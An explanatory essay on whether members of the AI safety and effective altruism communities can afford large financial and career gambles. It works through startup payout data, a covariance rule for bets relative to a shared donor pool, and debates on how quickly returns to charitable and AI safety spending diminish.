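# The portfolio argument for individual risk-taking in the AI safety movement

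## The argument that altruists in a community can afford to gamble

According to the portfolio argument, a member of an altruistic community may take large gambles with money or a career, because other members are working towards the same end and their money and work diversify the risk. One member's failure does little harm to the community's overall work, and somebody else's success makes up for it. People in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, developed the argument in the early 2010s, mostly as advice on careers and investments. It bears on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, because a few technology fortunes pay for much of that work.

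A software engineer might plan to donate everything she earns beyond her living costs. If she keeps her job, she will almost certainly donate $500,000 over the next few years. If she leaves to found a company, she has a 10% chance of having $10 million to donate and a 90% chance of having nothing. The expected value of a choice is the average of its outcomes, weighted by probability, so the startup's is $1 million, twice the job's. A risk-neutral person chooses the option with the highest expected value, however widely the outcomes vary, and would found the company even if success paid only $6 million.

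Most people would keep the job if the money were for themselves, and this is sensible because money spent on oneself has diminishing returns. Each extra dollar does less good than the one before. The first $50,000 of a yearly income pays for rent and food, and the second for a nicer car. Relative risk aversion measures how fast returns diminish. It is 0 if value is linear in money, 1 if value is logarithmic, and higher if returns fall faster. When a person's wealth doubles, the next dollar is worth as much as before at a relative risk aversion of 0, half as much at 1, and a quarter as much at 2.

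Suppose the engineer has $3 million, counting her future earnings, and a relative risk aversion of 2. Her utility from wealth W is then proportional to −1/W. With W in millions of dollars, the startup gives her an expected utility of 0.9 × (−1/3) + 0.1 × (−1/13), which equals −1/3.25. A guaranteed $3.25 million would leave her equally well off, so a gamble with an expected value of $1 million is worth $250,000 to her, half of what the job pays. She should therefore stay in the job if she wants the money for her own consumption, but perhaps join the startup if she plans to donate it.

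### Shulman's case for risky careers

In 2012, Carl Shulman turned that difference into career advice in *Salary or startup?*, a post for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good. His example is Sam, a Google programmer who wonders whether to put his savings into his own company. Sam's $120,000 salary already buys him a nice home, a nice car and sushi lunches. If the company failed, he could go back to programming, but he would have to spend less for some years.

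Shulman took the odds from a paper by two economists, Hall and Woodward (2007). *The Incentives to Start New Companies* followed the great majority of American companies that raised venture capital between 1987 and 2005, and calculated the value of the founders' shares when each company went public, was sold or closed. The average was $9.2 million per founding team, in 2006 dollars, but hardly any team received close to that amount.

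| Founders' payout per company (2006 dollars) | Share of companies | Share of all founders' payouts |
|---|---|---|
| Over $100 million | 1.9% | 50.9% |
| $10 million to $100 million | 11.0% | 40.7% |
| $1 million to $10 million | 19.7% | 7.7% |
| Under $1 million | 67.4% | 0.7% |

Two thirds of the companies left their founders with shares worth less than $1 million, and the top 2% produced about half of all the money. Nearly half of these outcomes are estimates for companies that had neither sold nor visibly failed by 2006, so the true spread is wider than the table suggests.

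Hall and Woodward then calculated the sure sum a founder should accept in place of the gamble, using the same method and $3 million of prior wealth as in the engineer's case. At a relative risk aversion of 0, that sum is the full $9.2 million. It drops to $2.0 million at 1, $0.9 million at 2 and $0.6 million at 3. An investor with shares in many startups could pay a founder far more than $0.9 million for the stake, and both would gain. Investors leave the risk with founders instead, because a founder who has cashed out has less reason to work hard, and because the founders most eager to sell would be those who knew their companies were weak.

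Shulman argued that altruists can take more risk with their donations than with their own spending. Sam gets little from a tenth pair of shoes, but his tenth donation can vaccinate a tenth child. He can therefore often treat a donation of $1,000 as no better than a one-in-ten chance of donating $10,000. Instead of giving $10,000 out of his salary, he could promise, for example, half of whatever his company earns him above $10 million. Allowing for risk, he would be no worse off in his own spending, and the people he wants to help would gain a great deal in expectation. Shulman called this a "free lunch", but added that Sam's donations must stay small relative to the cause, since very large ones would use up its best opportunities.

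The reasoning is sounder than the numbers. Shulman's post originally put founding teams' earnings at over $2.25 million a year, and a 2015 correction lowered this to about $1.4 million a year for each founder. The new figure came from *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship* (2010), in which Hall and Woodward put the average at $5.8 million per founder and found that almost three quarters of founders receive nothing when the company exits. For a founder with a relative risk aversion of 2, starting a company was worth barely more than a safe salaried job.

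Brian Tomasik, an essayist on altruism who had prompted the correction, raised further doubts in *Calculator for Expected Utility of Founding a Startup*. He pointed out that the data begin only once a company has won venture funding, and that they describe the average funded founder, while a reader may know that she is not among the most gifted. He added that altruists, too, should be somewhat averse to risk. He guessed that an attempt to win funding takes a year and a half and succeeds 30% of the time, and he reduced the largest payouts by 30%. On those guesses, founding a company came out only slightly ahead of a salaried job per hour worked, and other plausible guesses put the salaried job ahead. A startup is still a better deal for someone who does not mind the risk than for someone who does, but whether it beats a Google salary for a given engineer is much less clear.

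### From one donor to a pool

Shulman wrote about one donor facing a large cause. The portfolio argument covers many donors, so it matters whether their outcomes are correlated. Suppose a hundred engineers each found a company with a one-in-ten chance of making $10 million. If the companies succeed or fail independently, the total averages $100 million and usually lands between $70 million and $130 million, and the chance that all hundred fail is about one in 38,000. Risk specific to one bet is called idiosyncratic risk, and it averages out across many independent bets. If all hundred companies instead depend on a single new technology with a one-in-ten chance of working, the average is still $100 million, but the engineers together make either $1 billion or, nine times in ten, nothing. Risk that affects many members' bets together is common risk, which economists call systematic risk, and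 it does not average out.

Correlation measures how far two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If two of the engineers' companies are independent, both succeed 1% of the time and the correlation is 0. If they always succeed or fail together, both succeed 10% of the time and the correlation is 1. A joint success rate of 5.5% gives a correlation of 0.5.

Real startups carry both kinds of risk. To see how much of the risk averages out, Hall and Woodward repeated their calculation for a venture capitalist who collects all the managers' earnings from one fund, which typically holds dozens of companies. Those earnings average $22 million, and at a relative risk aversion of 2 they are worth $12 million, or 55% of the average, compared with only about 10% for the founder's stake. But founders' payouts also rose and fell together with the stock market, a risk that holding more startups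 would not have reduced. The payouts averaged around $10 million until 1999, jumped to about $50 million in 1999 and 2000, and then fell to about $3 million until 2003.

The community here is the AI safety movement, which includes researchers who try to make AI systems safe and controllable, people who work on policy and advocacy, the staff who run their organisations, and donors. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) put the field at about 1,100 full-time workers, 600 of them technical, up from 400 in 2022, though one reader objected that the count leaves out dozens of organisations. The movement overlaps with effective altruism but, as 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* notes, not perfectly. Global health and poverty were clearly the top cause among effective altruists in 2015, and according to *EA survey 2024 cause prioritization* only AI risk and animal welfare have gained ground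 since 2022. Coefficient Giving, which draws mainly on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, provides most effective altruist funding and is also the largest grantmaker in AI safety. For someone who cares about AI risk, the pool is all the money and work that people devote to reducing that risk, whether or not they are effective altruists. It does not include an effective altruist's donations to malaria nets, which do nothing to diversify bets on AI safety.

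In *Doing good together*, 80,000 Hours applied the idea of a shared pool to investments. Someone who puts all her wealth into one private business would normally be taking a foolish risk, but if other donors do not own that business, the community's holdings as a whole are still diversified. Conversely, if one large donor mainly holds Facebook stock, 80,000 Hours concluded that the others should avoid it. *The risk of concentrating wealth in a single asset* otherwise warns against such concentration, but makes an exception for altruists with shares in a private company that other altruists cannot buy. The same reasoning applies to jobs. Tomasik (2013) imagined two altruists who could each join a startup that gave them a 3% chance of earning $10 million. If they pick different startups, the chance that at least one of them earns the money nearly doubles.

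Put in the mouth of a single member, the portfolio argument runs as follows.

1. What matters is the pool, and not which member's money or work does the good.
2. My stake is a small part of the pool, so its value is roughly linear.
3. Other members' results are largely independent of mine.
4. If I lose, only my stake is lost.
5. Therefore I should maximise expected value.

The portfolio argument assumes risk neutrality about moral value and tries to establish risk neutrality about money and careers. A person is risk-neutral about moral value if she counts a one-in-ten chance of saving a hundred lives as equal to saving ten for certain. She is financially risk-neutral if she counts a one-in-ten chance of $10 million as equal to a certain $1 million. Financial risk neutrality follows from moral risk neutrality only if the last of the $10 million does about as much good, dollar for dollar, as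 the first.

Premise 2 restates Shulman's condition, and an example shows how much the argument depends on it. Suppose that the good a pool does grows with the logarithm of its size (a relative risk aversion of 1). If the rest of the pool holds $1 billion, the engineer's startup is worth 1.99 times as much as her job, almost the same as the two-to-one ratio of the expected dollars. If the rest of the pool holds only $1 million, the startup is worth 0.59 times as much as the job, and she should keep her salary. The results differ only because her stake is larger relative to the smaller pool.

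80,000 Hours' *Be more ambitious* describes the limit similarly. It suggests that giving up a certain $2 million in donations for a 20% chance of $20 million seems reasonable, but that giving up a certain $2 billion for a 20% chance of $10 billion does not obviously seem so. The comparison is not quite fair, because the smaller gamble doubles the expected sum while the larger one only matches it, so even slight risk aversion would rule out the larger.

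The arithmetic also relies on premise 3, because it held the rest of the pool fixed. If other donors grow rich in the same years as the engineer, her $10 million arrives when the cause needs it least. In *Risk aversion and investment for altruists*, Christiano (2013) set out the argument that altruists can take more risk because each is a tiny part of a large pool, then rejected it for this reason.

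Premise 4 fits a startup that closes quietly, where the founder loses some years of salary and the pool loses her donations, but it does not fit every bet. *Be more ambitious* advises eliminating options that could do serious harm before aiming high, and *Doing good together* asks members to be less willing to take risks with the community's reputation than they would be on their own. A company can also fail owing money to its customers, as the cryptocurrency exchange FTX did in 2022 after its founders had become major donors to effective altruist causes.

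## Measuring a bet by how it moves with everyone else's money

A bet adds less risk to the AI safety movement if it pays off when other donors are struggling, because a dollar does more good then than when they are prospering.

Suppose the pool is equally likely to hold $1.3 billion or $0.7 billion next year, and the value of the pool is logarithmic in its size (a relative risk aversion of 1). If a dollar added to a $1 billion pool is worth $1, an extra dollar is worth 77 cents in the good year and $1.43 in the bad one. A member can keep $1 million in cash or invest it in a venture that is equally likely to gain 96.8% or lose 63.2%. The venture's expected gain is 16.8%, or $168,000.

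If the venture's success is independent of the size of the pool, the expected gain is 16.8% in good and bad years alike, and the member should take the bet. But suppose the venture succeeds 85% of the time when the pool does well and only 15% of the time when it does badly, a correlation of 0.7. It then gains an average of 72.8% in good years and loses an average of 39.2% in bad ones. Each dollar staked brings a benefit of 0.728 × $0.77 in a good year and a cost of 0.392 × $1.43 in a bad one. Both come to 56 cents, so the bet is worth nothing to the movement, despite its expected gain of $168,000.

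### The covariance rule

The same reasoning gives a general rule. A bet's excess return is its return minus the return on a safe asset, such as short-term government debt. Volatility is the standard deviation of a return, a measure of how much it varies from year to year. In the example, the pool's volatility is 30% and the venture's is 80%. The covariance of two returns is their correlation multiplied by both volatilities, here 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.168.

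Let P be the pool's return over the next year and B the bet's excess return. A member moves a small fraction s of the pool from the safe asset into the bet, so the pool's return becomes P + sB. Its variance, the square of its volatility, is

var(P + sB) = var(P) + 2s × cov(P, B) + s² × var(B).

The bet's own variance appears only in the last term, where it is multiplied by s². For a stake of $1 million in a pool of $1 billion, s is 0.001. With the example's figures, the covariance term adds 0.000336 to the pool's variance, and the bet's own variance adds 0.00000064, about 1/500 as much.

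To find the return that makes up for the added risk, let V be the good that a pool does as a function of its size, counting today's pool as 1, and let V′ be the value of one more dollar. For small s,

V(1 + P + sB) ≈ V(1 + P) + s × B × V′(1 + P).

The bet therefore increases the expected good if the average of B × V′ is above zero. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so the condition becomes

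E[B] × E[V′] + cov(B, V′) > 0.

Relative risk aversion, written γ, is the percentage by which V′ falls when the pool grows by 1%. If the pool's return is one percentage point above its average, V′ is thus about γ percent below its own average, and cov(B, V′) is roughly −γ × E[V′] × cov(B, P). Dividing through by E[V′] leaves

E[B] > γ × cov(B, P).

A small bet is worth taking if its expected excess return exceeds relative risk aversion times the bet's covariance with the pool's return. In his asset pricing textbook, Cochrane derives the same rule for an ordinary investor, with her consumption in place of the pool's return. She does not mind volatile assets as long as her consumption stays steady, so an asset uncorrelated with her consumption needs to return no more than a safe one, however volatile it is and however much she dislikes risk. She will even buy home insurance that loses money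 on average, because it pays out when her house burns down.

For a bet with 80% volatility and a pool with 30% volatility, the rule gives these required excess returns per year:

| Correlation with the pool | Relative risk aversion 1 | Relative risk aversion 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −7.2% | −14.4% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 7.2% | 14.4% |
| 0.7 | 16.8% | 33.6% |
| 1 | 24% | 48% |

A person with all her wealth in the same bet needs a much higher expected return. Her wealth and the bet move together exactly, so the covariance is the bet's own variance, 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. At a relative risk aversion of 1, she needs an expected excess return of 64% to justify keeping her last dollar in the bet. (If she must stake everything or nothing, about 32% is enough, because the first dollars she stakes add less risk than the last.) A member of a community needs 17% at a correlation of 0.7 and nothing at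 a correlation of 0. The portfolio argument is therefore right that a member can accept bets that would be reckless for a person on her own, but at a correlation of 0.7 the member still needs about a quarter of the return that person would need.

Under the same rule, a member who has already put a fraction s of the pool into the bet must add γ × s × var(B) to the return she requires on the next dollar, where γ is her relative risk aversion. If γ is 1, she must add 0.06 percentage points for a stake of a thousandth of the pool, 6.4 points for a tenth and 32 points for a half. The addition is therefore negligible for an engineer with $1 million but large for a donor who supplies half of the movement's money.

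### Why a small donor is not automatically risk-neutral

Christiano worked through this problem in *Risk aversion and investment for altruists*. He started from the view that a small donor should be risk-neutral. He made an exception for donors with an unusual cause, because they might supply much of its funding and run into diminishing returns through their own giving alone.

Christiano then noticed that other donors' money also rises and falls. People who are 50% richer seem to give about 50% more to charity, though he said he lacked good data on how giving responds to markets. If the average investor does 10% better, a cause's expected donations then rise by about 10%, whether it has a million donors or one.

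This matters to a small donor only if her own investments move with everyone else's, and Christiano gave a reason to expect that they do. Suppose two investors have portfolios with the same expected return, a volatility of 20%, and a correlation of 0.5. If each swaps half of her portfolio for half of the other's, both keep their expected return and their volatility falls to about 17%. Investors gain from such swaps as long as their portfolios differ, so in an efficient market everyone ends up holding much the same mix. If an asset moves independently of the market, investors buy it to diversify, and it soon becomes part of that mix. When a donor loses 10% in a bad year, other donors have usually lost about 10% too.

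The same point holds in a thought experiment with no donors. A billionaire is saving for his own retirement, and the best portfolio for him is 60% stocks and 40% bonds. He divides his $1 billion equally among 1,000 managers, and 999 of them hold that mix. The last manager controls only a thousandth of the fortune, but that gives her no reason to put her $1 million entirely into stocks, because her stocks will fall when the other managers' stocks fall, and the billionaire will feel the combined loss.

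Her mistake would be hard to notice. Suppose stocks have a volatility of 16% and are expected to return three percentage points more than bonds, whose value is steady. If the billionaire's relative risk aversion is just under 2, his best mix is 60% stocks. If one manager moves entirely into stocks, he is worse off by the equivalent of about $4 a year. If all 1,000 do so, he is worse off by about $4 million a year. Near the best mix, the loss grows with the square of the deviation, so a thousand times as many managers making the mistake cost him a million times as much.

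The last manager should put all her money into whichever of stocks or bonds the others hold too little of. She manages so little that she can do this without overshooting, but her small size doesn't determine which she should buy. By contrast, if she had a private chance to bet on a coin toss at slightly favourable odds, she should stake her entire $1 million, because the coin has nothing to do with the other managers' results.

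Economists reached a similar conclusion about public projects in 1970. They proved that a government can ignore a project's risk if it spreads the net benefits over enough people and those benefits are independent of national income. Both conditions are necessary. When N people share a project equally, the project's own variance costs each of them an amount proportional to 1/N², so the total cost shrinks towards zero as N grows. The covariance with income costs each person an amount proportional to 1/N, so that total does not shrink. Critics replied that few real projects meet the independence condition, partly because taxes tie a project's returns to people's incomes.

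Christiano still concluded that altruists should favour risky assets, but not because they are small investors. Ordinary investors seem to dislike risk so much that stocks have returned about three percentage points a year more than safe bonds. Christiano considered logarithmic value a fairly cautious assumption for most causes, and on that assumption the extra return more than compensates for the risk. He also suspected that other altruists invest as timidly as everyone else. If so, an altruist who buys bonds is adding to a pool that already holds plenty of them.

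If the pool holds 60% stocks with a volatility of 16% and 40% steady bonds, its volatility is 9.6%. Under the covariance rule, more stocks must then earn a premium of 0.16 × 0.096, or about 1.5%, for each unit of relative risk aversion. A 3% premium is enough if relative risk aversion is no higher than about 1.95. If the pool is entirely in stocks, the required premium rises to about 2.6% per unit, and 3% is enough only up to a relative risk aversion of about 1.2. Whether to buy more stocks depends on what the pool already holds and on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable as the pool grows. Christiano judged that rate by intuition.

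The premium of stocks over bonds may not be a reward for risk. A reader of the post cited Eric Falkenstein's book *Finding Alpha* for evidence that low-risk shares have done better than high-risk ones. By the same account, private companies have done no better than listed ones. If that is right, choosing the riskiest stocks would add to the pool's covariance without raising its expected return.

### Startups carry both kinds of risk

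Christiano's other exception was the small company, whose payoff he described as "only weakly correlated with the market". Founders have to keep most of their company's risk themselves. Founding a company is therefore unattractive to an ordinary person, which makes it a better opportunity for an altruist.

Much of what happens to a startup is idiosyncratic. Its product may not work, its founders may quarrel, or a rival may launch first. But a startup also needs investors, customers with money to spend, and eventually an acquirer or stock-market investors to buy its shares. In a slump, all of these become scarcer for every startup at once.

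The common part is easy to underestimate because startups have no daily market price. A venture fund may keep a company at last year's valuation for months after the stock market has fallen, so comparing the fund's return with the market's return in the same quarter will show little connection. *Measuring Risk for Venture Capital and Buyout Portfolios (Digest Summary)* (Szudejko, 2013) describes a correction for this lag by Susan Woodward, who co-wrote the studies of founders' earnings. Woodward used 86 quarters of data, from 1990 to 2011, and compared venture returns with the market's returns in both the current quarter and earlier ones. She also accounted for how each reported return depends on the previous one.

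She reports beta, the percentage by which an asset typically moves when the market moves by 1%. Venture capital had a beta of about 1.64, more than double the figure from the standard method. A 10% fall in the stock market would therefore lower the value of a venture portfolio by about 16%, though part of the fall wouldn't appear in the accounts until some quarters later. Buyout funds, which mostly purchase established companies, had a beta of about 0.90. Szudejko notes that the figures may be somewhat too high, because the data come from an advisory firm whose clients tolerate more risk than most investors. The method works only for broad collections of funds, so it measures the risk that remains after individual companies' gains and losses average out.

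Estimates of the correlation between startups as a group and public stocks are around 0.7. Reported valuations give about 0.6, and corrected ones give 0.7 to 0.8. A beta of 1.64 fits this range, since it implies a correlation between 0.66 and 0.75 if stocks have a volatility of 16% and a broad venture portfolio has a volatility of 35% to 40%.

A single startup has the same beta on average, but its correlation with the stock market is lower because its own ups and downs are far larger. With a volatility of 80%, a beta of 1.64 implies a correlation of only about 0.33. Christiano's description is therefore accurate for one company, but a weak correlation does not make the common risk small. Covariance with the market equals beta times the market's variance, so it is about 4.2% for both the single company and the broad portfolio. At a relative risk aversion of 1, an altruist whose fellow donors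 hold ordinary stocks should require an excess return of about 4% from either one.

The earlier required return of 17% assumed a correlation of 0.7 between one highly volatile bet and the pool. If the pool has a volatility of 30% and moves in step with the general stock market, a typical startup's correlation with it is 0.33, and the required return falls to about 8%. The 17% figure better suits a startup in the same industry as the companies that made the movement's main donors rich, because problems that an outside investor would see as idiosyncratic, such as a collapse in demand for one kind of software, then hurt the founder and the donors together.

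Founders who accept this advice raise the pool's exposure to the market even when their companies differ, so members without startups may need to hold safer assets to compensate. An altruist who founds a company doesn't need to worry about company-specific risk, which accounts for most of a single startup's volatility. If the company's correlation with the market is 0.33, only about a ninth of its variance comes from the market.

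### Choosing assets to improve the whole pool

An altruist with a small share of the pool should choose the purchase that most improves everyone's combined holdings, even if her own account looks badly diversified.

The covariance rule scores each asset by its expected excess return minus the return the rule requires. The table compares four choices for a member with a tiny share of a pool that other donors keep in global stocks. The hedged fund in the third row buys cheap stocks that have recently been rising, and bets against the market when prices trend downwards. Managed futures are funds that follow price trends in commodities, currencies and bonds. The expected returns are illustrative guesses. In the last column, relative risk aversion is 2 instead of 1, and the other donors have borrowed to buy more stocks, which raises the pool's volatility from 16% to 30%.

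| Asset | Expected excess return | Volatility | Correlation with the pool | Score, cautious pool | Score, risky pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global stocks | 3% | 16% | 1.0 | 0.4% | −6.6% |
| Cheap, rising stocks | 6% | 16% | 0.8 | 4.0% | −1.7% |
| The same with a hedge | 6% | 13% | 0.5 | 5.0% | 2.1% |
| Managed futures | 3% | 15% | 0 | 3.0% | 3.0% |

How much a member should value low correlation depends on how much risk the other donors are already taking. With the cautious pool, the hedged fund is the best choice, and even the unhedged stocks beat managed futures despite their high correlation with what others own. For an asset with 16% volatility, lowering the correlation by 0.1 is worth only about a quarter of a percentage point of return per year, so a member should mostly look for high expected returns. With the risky pool, the same reduction is worth almost a full percentage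 point, and managed futures are the best choice.

A small donor's realistic options are to choose a different asset from the other donors, perhaps with modest borrowing or a modest bet against the stocks they hold. Correcting the whole pool by herself would require too large a bet. If she holds 1% of the money and the other 99% is in stocks, she would have to bet against the stock market with about 49 times her own wealth to halve the pool's exposure. A 2% rise in share prices would then wipe out her wealth, and no broker would lend on those terms.

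The scores are only as accurate as the guesses about future returns. Investors can estimate volatility and correlation fairly well from past data, but expected returns are much harder to predict, and an investor who picks the highest score will tend to pick the asset whose return she has most overestimated. A strategy's strong past returns may be partly due to luck, and other investors may since have copied it. This uncertainty is a reason to spread money over several promising assets, even for a donor who is indifferent to idiosyncratic risk.

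The money behind one cause may be invested differently from the stock market as a whole. Christiano's example is donors who care about vegetarianism. Their money matters most when the meat industry is thriving, so they might want investments that do well then and badly if McDonald's goes out of business. But if they all invest that way, the failure of McDonald's would bankrupt the entire cause, and an extra dollar for vegetarianism would no longer be less valuable at that point. Donors who share a cause should therefore choose investments that differ from one another's, even when each donor accounts for a tiny part of world philanthropy.

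### How closely the value of donations follows the stock market

Some effective altruists, mostly thinking of global poverty, object that this argument exaggerates the link between share prices and the value of a donation. Rural households in Africa grow about half of the calories they eat, and neither their harvests nor their governments' health budgets track the stock market from year to year. Droughts and earthquakes happen whether stocks are up or down. Even the link between stocks and the wider economy is weak, and countries with faster economic growth have tended to have lower stock returns. On this view, a dollar for malaria nets does about as much good after a crash as before it, so altruists can hold more stocks than people who invest for themselves.

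The objection is right about short-run changes, and the covariance rule can account for it. The pool in the rule should include every resource that affects how much good an extra dollar does, whatever its source. If half of those resources are steady and half move with the market, the pool's volatility halves, and so does every required return. The 17% in the earlier example becomes about 8%.

Over decades the link is probably stronger. If world stocks lost 10% a year for thirty years, poor countries would almost certainly be poorer than if stocks had gained 10% a year, and governments and philanthropists would have less to spend on them. This matters for an endowment meant to last for generations, but a donor who plans to spend her money within a few years can reasonably ignore most of it.

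AI safety has a less steady funding base than global health because a few technology fortunes pay for much of its research and advocacy. A foundation can keep its grants level through a bad year, but a lasting fall in its endowment still reduces what it can spend later. The more serious complication is that AI safety's need for money may also change with the market. If technology shares rise sharply because AI is advancing faster than expected, safety work may become more urgent just as donors grow richer, and an extra dollar in a boom might then be worth as much as one in a slump.

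## How quickly extra AI safety money loses value

To judge a small bet, a member of the AI safety movement needs to know how closely the bet moves with other donors' money and how fast the movement's returns diminish. The rate at which returns diminish also determines how much risk the movement should take as a whole. The examples so far have assumed a relative risk aversion of 1 or 2.

### The curve from spending to good done

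If AI safety money went to the best uses first, the first $10 million a year would pay for the most valuable work, the next $10 million for slightly less valuable work, and so on. A graph of total good done against total spending would rise steeply at first and then flatten. Relative risk aversion measures how quickly it flattens.

If relative risk aversion is a constant γ, multiplying the pool by m changes the good it does by

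(m^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ),

or by the natural logarithm of m if γ is 1. The table applies this to a pool of $1 billion, in units where one more dollar today is worth $1. The fourth column gives the chance of winning that would justify staking half the pool on a bet that doubles it. The last column gives the best share of the pool to hold in stocks, if stocks have a volatility of 16% and return three percentage points more than safe assets. A share above 100% means borrowing to buy more.

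| Relative risk aversion | Harm from losing half | Benefit from doubling | Chance of winning needed | Best share in stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 million | $1,000 million | 33% | No limit |
| 0.38 | $563 million | $866 million | 39% | 308% |
| 1 | $693 million | $693 million | 50% | 117% |
| 2 | $1,000 million | $500 million | 67% | 59% |
| 3 | $1,500 million | $375 million | 80% | 39% |

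If relative risk aversion is 0, doubling the pool of money does twice as much good as halving it does harm. If it is 1, the good and the harm are equal. If it is 3, halving the pool does four times as much harm as doubling it does good, because an extra dollar is worth eight times what it is now after the loss and an eighth of what it is now after the gain. A movement with a risk aversion of 0.38 should borrow heavily to invest, while one with a risk aversion of 3 should keep most of its money in safe assets.

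### Whether charity differs from personal spending

Most effective altruists who wrote about investing assumed that charitable returns diminish slowly. The economist Philip Trammell challenged this assumption in *Against much financial risk tolerance* (2023). Households generally behave as if their relative risk aversion is well above 1, and Trammell took that as his starting point for philanthropy. If a donor's only aim is to support many identical poor families, she should take the risks those families would take for themselves. He admitted that this argument was weak but thought the arguments for the usual alternative, a logarithmic curve, were no better.

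One of those arguments is that spending on research has logarithmic returns. If nobody knows how hard a problem is, solving it may be as likely to cost between $1 million and $10 million as between $10 million and $100 million. Each tenfold increase in spending would then solve the same number of additional problems. Trammell answered that the assumption about difficulty already contains the conclusion, and that solving twice as many problems need not do twice as much good.

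He gave more weight to donors' freedom to fund new causes. Suppose many causes are equally important but start with different amounts of funding, spread evenly from zero upwards. A donor funds the least-funded causes first, bringing more of them up to the same level as her budget grows. When that level doubles, she supports twice as many causes and gives each twice as much on average, so her budget has quadrupled. If relative risk aversion within each cause is 2, doubling the level cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter. The value of an extra dollar is therefore inversely proportional to her budget, which means her relative risk aversion across all causes is 1, half the figure for a single cause.

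Peter Favaloro, who worked at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) but wrote in a personal capacity, replied that the same effect occurs within each cause. A malaria charity starts in the regions where its money goes furthest, then improves its work there while expanding into slightly less promising regions. Open Philanthropy had estimated a relative risk aversion of about 0.38 for the top charities of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities. On that estimate, spending 10% more lowers the value of the next dollar by about 3.8%.

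Trammell objected that the estimate holds all other spending fixed, although governments and other donors tend to have more money when a charity's own supporters do. Favaloro doubted that this correction could raise the figure above 1. He still shared Trammell's caution about investments, because he did not trust models of this kind as a guide to how much risk to take.

AI safety donors can also spread their money, for instance across technical research, policy, information security and public advocacy. But those projects compete for the same few experienced people, whereas a malaria charity can often find another village to serve. So spreading money probably does less to slow diminishing returns in AI safety than in global health. A donor who also cares about other causes can give to them once AI safety has run out of good projects.

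Trammell also modelled spending to prevent an existential catastrophe, one that would destroy humanity or its long-term prospects. He assumed that each extra unit of spending removes the same proportion of the remaining risk, as if it bought one more independent safeguard. If the initial risk is b and each $1 billion multiplies it by p, the chance of avoiding catastrophe after spending x billion dollars is 1 − b × p^x, and relative risk aversion is −x × ln(p). If each $1 billion removes 10% of the remaining risk, relative risk aversion is 0.1 at $1 billion, about 1 at $10 billion and about 3 at $30 billion. A movement in this position should therefore be almost risk-neutral when its spending is small and become more cautious as its spending grows.

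A commenter, Simon_M, dismissed this model as totally unrealistic. He argued that not knowing the shape of the curve was no reason to think it could have any shape. Trammell had meant only to show that the curve could be flatter or steeper than a household's. The model is not evidence that relative risk aversion is high, because nobody has measured how much risk a billion dollars removes. It does show that relative risk aversion can rise as a field grows, so a bet that suits AI safety at one size may be too risky when the field is ten times larger.

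Simon_M concluded that altruists should take more risk than ordinary investors, mainly because a donor can always help one more person and because the value of her donations depends less on share prices. The first reason is weaker for AI safety, because an additional safety researcher needs training, a mentor and a worthwhile project, whereas a donor giving cash to poor households can easily help one more. Trammell concluded that altruists should take about as much risk as large foundations, which hold roughly 70% of their money in shares, only slightly more than the 60% often recommended to individuals.

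### Donations that have not arrived yet

A young worker has few savings but can expect decades of wages. Because wages are fairly steady, they resemble a large holding of bonds, and she can reasonably put all her savings into stocks. Some effective altruists applied this reasoning to their movement, since most of the money it will ever spend belongs to people who have not yet donated it.

Trammell accepted the method but thought that future donations were more like a risky stock than like wages. Causes go in and out of fashion, and much new money for effective altruism comes from founders of technology startups, whose wealth rises and falls more sharply than the market. Suppose the movement has $1 billion in hand, expects future donations worth $4 billion today, and wants 60% of the total exposed to the stock market. If future donations are as steady as bonds, it can put the whole $1 billion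 into stocks and still have only 20% exposed. If they behave like stocks, 80% is exposed even when the $1 billion is all in cash, so the movement should hold no stocks.

Simon_M agreed that donations are more volatile than wages, but he argued that effective altruism's income had grown much faster than a typical worker's. He added that if the movement turned out to be a fad, it would have been better to fund it less. This second point holds if donors leave AI safety because the danger proves small, but not if they leave because their shares have collapsed or the subject has become politically awkward. In those cases the danger remains and there is less money to address it.

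Trammell added that falling budgets are harmful in themselves. An organisation that loses funding has to dismiss staff, move to a smaller office and abandon unfinished projects, and it does not recover those losses if the money returns a year later. A movement that funds salaries therefore has a reason to prefer steady income, even if its long-run returns diminish slowly.

### What is known about AI safety

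AI safety has no public estimate comparable to GiveWell's 0.38. When Trammell wrote, Open Philanthropy staff were working on estimates for causes besides global health but did not want to publish their early results. One of them told him that they had given some weight to an argument for the logarithmic curve that he considered mistaken. The remaining evidence is about how fast funders have increased their spending and what they think it achieved.

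Some evidence suggests that returns diminish slowly. The problem is large relative to the budget. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimated that philanthropic spending on climate change in 2023 was $9 billion to $15 billion, about 20 times its estimate for AI safety and security in 2024. New ideas have also created more to fund. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), more capable AI models had made safety experiments easier by early 2025, so technical research lacked money and people more than it lacked promising directions. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* also judged that opportunities for technical grants were significantly better than in 2021. An extra dollar can keep its value if the number of good projects grows as fast as the money available.

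Coefficient Giving's technical safety team increased its grants from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, a team member wrote that the team had also roughly tripled its staff in a year, and that it thought its impact per dollar had stayed about the same. Taken literally, this implies a relative risk aversion close to 0. But because the staff grew too, the comparison does not show what more money would have done without more people to assess proposals. The team was also judging its own work, within a year or so of making the grants.

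Other evidence points to a shortage of people. A Coefficient Giving team leader wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and that without one the money would usually go unspent for another year. Founders are also scarce. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* reported that funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support.

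The blogger Scott Alexander, who has made grants for another AI safety funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted that a shortage of grantmakers was limiting spending. He named five established organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people for a month or two to distribute millions of dollars to such groups, he wrote, and he didn't see why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same. The team leader answered that some groups want money from other donors, some have needs the staff have not had time to investigate, and some could use more money productively, but not productively enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard.

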